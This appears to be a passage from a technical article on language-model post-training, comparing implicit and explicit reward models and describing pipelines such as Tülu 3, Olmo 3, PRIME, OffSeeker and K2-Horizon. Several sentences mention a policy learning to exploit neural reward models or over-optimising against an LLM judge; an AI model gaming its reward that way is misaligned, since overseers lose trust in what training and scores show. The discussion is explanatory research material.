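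One explanation for the difference is how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the network's internal vector for the whole response. Training it on a pair of chosen and rejected responses also raises the scores of other responses whose vectors are closer to the chosen one's than to the rejected one's. Since these vectors tend to reflect meaning, the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too.

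The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose each response is a single token and training changes only the output vectors used to score tokens. A DPO update then changes only the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The difference in score between any two unseen tokens stays the same, so the implicit reward can do no better than chance at ranking them. In longer responses, the tokens that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability. Training that makes "agree" more likely may therefore make "support" less likely in that place and lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase that uses it.

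Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing, because training had shifted their rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

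The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked a pair correctly.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
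| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General instructions and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows a serious problem for reasoning, because the implicit reward was almost perfect on solutions like those in its training data but close to chance on another set of mathematics pairs. Correct solutions can be written in many ways, so a judge that relies on wording may miss most of them. However, explicit reward models are not more accurate everywhere. In the third row, after training on general instructions, the implicit reward was better than the explicit one at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not know why.

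Explicit reward models also separated responses by wider margins on all these tests, after adjusting for the scale of their scores. Wider margins imply greater reward variance, which can speed up reinforcement learning.

### Where the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues use the gap in difficulty between judging a response and writing one to explain why policies trained online against a reward model beat policies trained offline with DPO. They also use it to explain why explicit reward models predict held-out preferences better than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues dispute only this second explanation, and accept that the gap may explain why reinforcement learning produces better policies.

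They object that an implicit reward can rank responses correctly without the policy becoming likely to generate correct ones. The implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the implicit reward can rank every solution correctly while the policy still succeeds only about once in seven million attempts.

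They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be hard. They trained a model with a billion parameters on correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. But the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes, even for networks in the training data.

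This shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even when solutions are hard to write. It doesn't show which route produces a better policy, because Razin and colleagues did not train a policy against the explicit reward model. It also covers only one task, and the implicit reward may need more data on others, as it does in Shi and colleagues' example.

Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on wording could also contribute to the gap between policies. Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L test can't separate this explanation from their own, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words and so would put a model that relies on wording at little disadvantage. A better test would use a task where answers are easy to judge but correct ones vary widely in wording, and would measure both the reward models' accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies.

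### Using the implicit reward as a judge

Any DPO policy can serve as a reward model if its reference model is available. RewardBench uses these implicit rewards to rank DPO policies alongside explicit reward models, and Swamy and colleagues note that the explicit models lead the ranking. But the ranked models also differ in their starting models and data, so Razin and colleagues' matched comparison is better evidence about how the two kinds of reward differ.

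An implicit reward can be useful even when it is less accurate than an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and used an implicit reward to choose among them, which improved the win rate. Using an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs gave considerably better results.

The implicit reward's main attraction for reasoning is that it can score steps without step labels. Under the best policy, a step's implicit reward is the change it makes in the solution's prospects:

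$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,s_{<k})}=Q(s)-V(s_{<k}),\qquad V(s_{<k})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s_{<k})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

In the earlier example, the better step's probability rises from 50% to 68%, so its implicit reward is 0.31. The worse step's is −0.46. A step that only restates the problem leaves the chance of success unchanged and scores zero, so adding such steps doesn't increase the total reward, whereas with some process reward models it does. But a false statement that doesn't affect the answer, such as the one in Trace C of the face-mask problem, also scores about zero.

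Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training method, PRIME, on this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They train a second language model so that the implicit reward of a whole solution predicts the checker's verdict. They then use the log ratio at each token as that token's reward, and combine it with the checker's verdict to train the policy. They keep updating the second model on the policy's latest solutions, using only the checker's labels. Because the implicit reward comes from a separate network, PRIME does not save memory the way DPO does.

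Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME scored 15.1 points higher on average than the SFT model across several reasoning benchmarks. This gain includes all the improvement from reinforcement learning with a checker. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps as training on the checker's verdicts alone, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

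## How current training pipelines combine pairs, checkers and reward models

Developers who publish their recipes often use several of these methods in one pipeline. Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The DPO stage covered many kinds of request, while RLVR concentrated on tasks where a program can check the response, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

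*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3's developers built its preference pairs. They took 271,000 prompts, sampled responses from strong models such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with a lower-scoring response, as the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76.0% to 84.2% on GSM8K and from 31.2% to 42.6% on MATH, before any training with a checker.

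DeepSeek-R1 had no DPO stage and learned mathematics, code and logic mainly from checkers. According to their 2025 report, its developers avoided neural reward models in this part of the training because the policy may learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. They did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which could not be judged by rules. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, while the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

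### Pairs in which both responses are weak

Tülu 3's pairs came from models much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them. Geng and colleagues asked whether this was necessary. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a pair can improve a model that could already write something as good as the chosen response, as long as that response is better than the rejected one in a way that matters.

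They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The pairs trained the model to write more or fewer headings but did not set a target number.

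Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's pairs with responses from two small models of the same family. They assumed that the larger model's response was always better, so they needed no judge. GPT-4o's judgements matched this assumption for 80.5% of the pairs in one dataset they checked. The table shows the results of training the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO.

| Preference pairs | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 tests |
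|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 31.2% | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8% | 39.9% | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5% | 40.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4% | 42.6% | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 84.2% | 42.6% | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original ones, and generating the responses took about 6% as much computation. However, the small models were weaker than the model being trained only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1% on MATH, twice that model's score, so its chosen solutions may have taught some mathematics directly. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence that a weaker model's responses can improve a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2% there, but pairs that used its responses as the chosen ones raised the stronger model from 76.0% to 79.8%.

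Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that decides which side of a plane a point falls on. A vector represents each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine between that vector and the correct one. Call this cosine $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. A small step changes the student's cosine in proportion to

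$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,e,$$

where $e$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error.

Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 (accuracies of 60% and 53%) and the student has a cosine of 0.8 (80%). The first term is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves if $e$ is small, even though both teachers are much less accurate. For a student with 90% accuracy, the term falls to 0.02. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $e$ is close to zero. But language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, which would make the improvement less certain.

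Training on pairs with a gap in quality does not always improve the policy. Geng and colleagues built pairs from every combination of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap between the responses widened, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, and then levelled off. But training the 8-billion-parameter policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during this training, which is likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was especially harmful here because even the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own.

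### Olmo 3's pairs of reasoning traces

Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI, applies delta learning to long reasoning traces. Its reasoning versions, called Olmo 3 Think, have 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report scores after each training stage and release the data and intermediate models, so readers can see what each stage contributed.

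Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for SFT, with reasoning traces mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, they collected 200,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, science, chat and safety. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen trace for each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. They filtered the chosen traces, but not the rejected ones, for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers' models. The label depends only on which model wrote the trace, so the chosen trace can occasionally have the wrong answer.

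This differs from pairing a policy's own correct and incorrect samples. A trace from a model with 0.6 billion parameters may contain mistakes that the policy would rarely make, and the squeezing effect makes such rejected responses risky. Ettinger and colleagues found that they had to stop training early to get good results, and they also tuned the dataset size.

They compared DPO with further SFT on the chosen traces, starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

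| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen traces) | 83.2 | 71.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected traces) | 35.1 | 15.2% | 34.4% | 62.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Further SFT on the chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8% | 55.1% | 76.0% |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces lowered the score on all ten tests. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these traces were worse than those the model had already learned from. That is plausible, but Qwen3 32B scores 13 points higher than the model being trained, and Geng and colleagues had found that SFT on responses from stronger models helped Tülu 3. The result may depend on how much imitation training a model has already had. Unsuitable training settings could also have contributed, since SFT can damage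 a well-trained model if the updates are too large.

The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell after DPO even though Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B by 25 points on that test. A large gap in ability between the two models that supplied the responses doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn that ability from the pairs.

### Scores after each stage

The developers trained the final models with DPO and then with reinforcement learning, using a form of GRPO. They released the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. In the table, ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and IFBench tests whether a model follows kinds of instructions that the developers kept out of training.

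| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 93.8% |
| IFBench | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% |

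On AIME 2025, DPO added 4.5 points and the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added 1.8. The longer run added another 5.6, and scores were still rising when the developers ran out of computing resources. Each AIME score is an average over 32 attempts per problem. On LiveCodeBench, nearly all the improvement came from DPO.

DPO lowered both instruction-following scores. The size of the drop on IFEval is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 83.7% after SFT and 82.3% after DPO, a fall of 1.4 points instead of 3.3. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell too, by about two points on each test. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores above their pre-DPO levels, because programs can check many of these instructions and the developers included over 30,000 such prompts.

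Chat quality moved the other way. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points, and the longer reinforcement learning run then brought it back to its starting level. Neither stage improved everything, which is one practical reason to use both.

How much each stage contributes also depends on what the model already knows. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without a long thinking trace. Its AIME 2025 score was 8.2% after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. In this model, reinforcement learning added more than twice as much as DPO, whereas the Think model already had much of its ability on these problems after SFT on long traces. The Instruct model's preference data also differed, adding pairs judged by a language model, multi-turn conversations, and changes that favoured concise responses.

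### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO first

We can't tell from scores after successive stages whether DPO was necessary, because reinforcement learning alone might have produced the same gains. To test this at the 7-billion-parameter size, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT model and the DPO model.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
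|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 45.8% | 77.9% |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 74.6% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 48.6% | 75.9% |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0% | 62.4% | 70.7% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2% | 64.2% | 73.4% | 50.2% | 82.3% |

All three stages together gave the best average. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points on average to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so these figures don't support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that it improves the model more when it follows DPO. The DPO model started higher and kept most of its lead after reinforcement learning.

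The evidence comes from one run with DPO and one without. About a third of the final 2.2-point difference comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the developers' measurements. Without GPQA, the run with DPO would still lead by 1.6 points. After DPO, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, so its benefit in this experiment was mainly on other tests.

The DPO runs in this comparison also had extra information, because their pairs contained traces from Qwen3 32B that were not available to reinforcement learning from the SFT model. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding a DPO stage with new data, and provides little evidence about how the two losses would compare on the same information.

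This extra information may also explain why the DPO model did better than the SFT model at pass@k on AIME problems for every number of attempts up to 32, even though its responses were less varied. Ettinger and colleagues interpret this result as an expansion of what the model can solve. The sharpening account of RLVR doesn't rule this out for DPO, since the policy can learn things from the contrast between the two Qwen models that its own samples don't contain. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't solve a problem before DPO.

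### The cost of each stage

Ettinger and colleagues report the number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the elapsed time for the 32-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the two gives the approximate figures below. The reinforcement learning run used 20 machines to generate responses and eight for training, each with eight GPUs. The estimate for this run assumes that its first part used the same machines as the extension.

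| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates | 256 for each rate | 36 hours | 36,900 |
| DPO | 64 for each job | About 18 hours to try all learning rates | At most 1,150 per job |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 224 | About 5 days | 26,900 |
| Reinforcement learning, extension | 224 | 21 days | 112,900 |

At Ettinger and colleagues' price of $2 per GPU-hour, a DPO job would cost at most $2,300. The first part of the reinforcement learning would cost about $54,000 and the extension $226,000. In practice, the DPO stage took several days because the cluster was unstable.

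The DPO figure excludes generating the 400,000 traces for the pairs, half of which came from a 32-billion-parameter model. If that model's traces averaged 10,000 tokens, it alone would have generated two billion tokens. Developers can reuse stored traces while they try different learning rates for DPO, whereas every reinforcement learning run has to generate its own.

Generating responses takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the machines that updated the policy spent 75% of their time waiting for them. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, so a system that waited for the longest one in each batch before starting the next batch would have wasted up to 54% of its generation capacity.

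The developers avoided this by starting a new response as soon as another finished. They also sent updated weights to the generating machines without stopping them, so one trace could contain tokens from several versions of the policy. These and other engineering changes increased output from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second in a controlled speed test. Training a 7-billion-parameter model, which had taken 15 days, took six on the newer system, with similar results. DPO's cost advantage therefore depends partly on how well developers engineer the alternative.

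### Judgement by a language model

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used both checkers and a language model as a judge. About a fifth of its 105,000 prompts were general chat, and Qwen3 32B, with its thinking mode off, scored those responses from 0 to 1. It compared some responses with a reference answer and judged the quality of others without one. This judge does the same job as a generative reward model, but the developers prompted an existing model instead of training one for the purpose.

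They included chat because training on a single domain could damage performance in others. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instructions that a program could check, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell. Training on all the domains together gave similar IFEval results and kept the AlpacaEval 2 score high. Training rewards in each domain were lower with the mixture, but test scores were not, which could mean that the mixture made it harder for the model to exploit any one source of reward.

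Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and report that this caused no over-optimisation. This result is easier to understand for the checked prompts than for chat. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell during the 32-billion-parameter run, which could be a sign of over-optimisation against the judge or a side effect of training on mathematics and instructions.

Reinforcement learning is expensive and slow for research agents, which is another reason to train them on fixed pairs. These agents answer a question by searching the web, reading pages and running code over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that 50 training steps with GRPO for an 8-billion-parameter agent cost about $350 in web search fees, and each training step took 20 to 30 minutes. Large batches of searches can also exceed a provider's limits and interrupt training.

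Zhou and colleagues trained their own agent, OffSeeker, with SFT on 33,000 successful searches and then DPO on about 21,000 pairs. To build the pairs, the SFT model attempted each question several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The questions had known answers, but the researchers used these scores because they wanted labels that reflected the whole search. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per question. The table's right-hand column shows another agent of the same size, trained with online reinforcement learning.

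| Test | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer-8B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2% | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| BrowseComp | 10.6% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. The agents in the last two columns each score higher on three of the six tests, so the paper's claim that a strong small agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning is reasonable. Reinforcement learning could still add a lot, though. In the same paper's results, it raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-v2, an agent with 30 billion parameters, from 28.3% after SFT to 44.1%, but lowered DeepDive-9B's from 15.7% to 15.1%. The fairest comparison would be with a version of OffSeeker trained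 with reinforcement learning, which the main results don't include.

Zhou and colleagues report no additional search fees for training OffSeeker, but this excludes the searches needed to build the dataset. At four pairs per question, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 questions and about 21,000 attempts. The agent that Zhou and colleagues used to measure the difficulty of their questions averaged 11 tool calls per attempt. At that rate, 21,000 attempts would require over 230,000 calls. Other developers can avoid this expense by using the public dataset, unless they need pairs for a new task.

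### Recipes from 2026

Not all reasoning models have been trained with DPO. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects to build open reasoning models had left out preference training, partly because developers saw it as a way to match human tastes. Some newer pipelines use preference pairs only for a narrow purpose, and others replace them with another source of feedback.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. After pretraining and further training on long documents, code and agent tasks, the developers made five copies of this model and trained each with reinforcement learning in a different area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following together with declining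 when appropriate. A verifier scored the outcome of each attempt. Merging the weights of the five copies into one model then took a few minutes and kept most of the gains.

SFT came last in this pipeline, after reinforcement learning. The developers used it to correct weaknesses in the combined model, such as difficulty with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, with five runs in parallel, and SFT took 8.6 days. Because the reinforcement learning runs overlapped, their elapsed time understates how much computation they used.

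Only the recipes for the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters use preference pairs. Long agent tasks had made these small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly. After SFT, the developers collected examples of the models' own loops, built pairs from them and trained briefly with final token preference optimisation. Pairs suit this problem because the loops are easy to recognise and the rejected responses come from the model itself.

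The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, needed a different training order. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made its responses too uniform, so the developers alternated between mathematics and code. They finished with on-policy distillation from several teacher models instead of SFT.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model from Meta designed to run on users' own devices. Its second training stage is also on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and at every token a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student begins the face-mask problem with "3 +", as in Trace B, the teacher might give the multiplication sign a probability of 95% after the "3" and the plus sign 2%, so the student is corrected at the token where it went wrong.

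This method uses fresh samples and takes its labels from a model. It provides far more feedback per trace than a preference label or a checker's result. But it needs a teacher model that is good at the task, and the teacher's feedback may be poor when the student reaches a partial solution that the teacher would never produce. For Muse Glimmer, Meta follows this method with a final stage of reinforcement learning that combines learned reward models, verifiers and signals of success on agent tasks.

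Developers of closed models publish much less about how they combine these methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe reinforcement learning in general terms in their model documentation, but generally don't disclose their loss functions, the size and source of their preference data, or scores after each training stage. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a closed model's reasoning ability comes from pairs, reward models or checkers, or whether its developer uses DPO at all.
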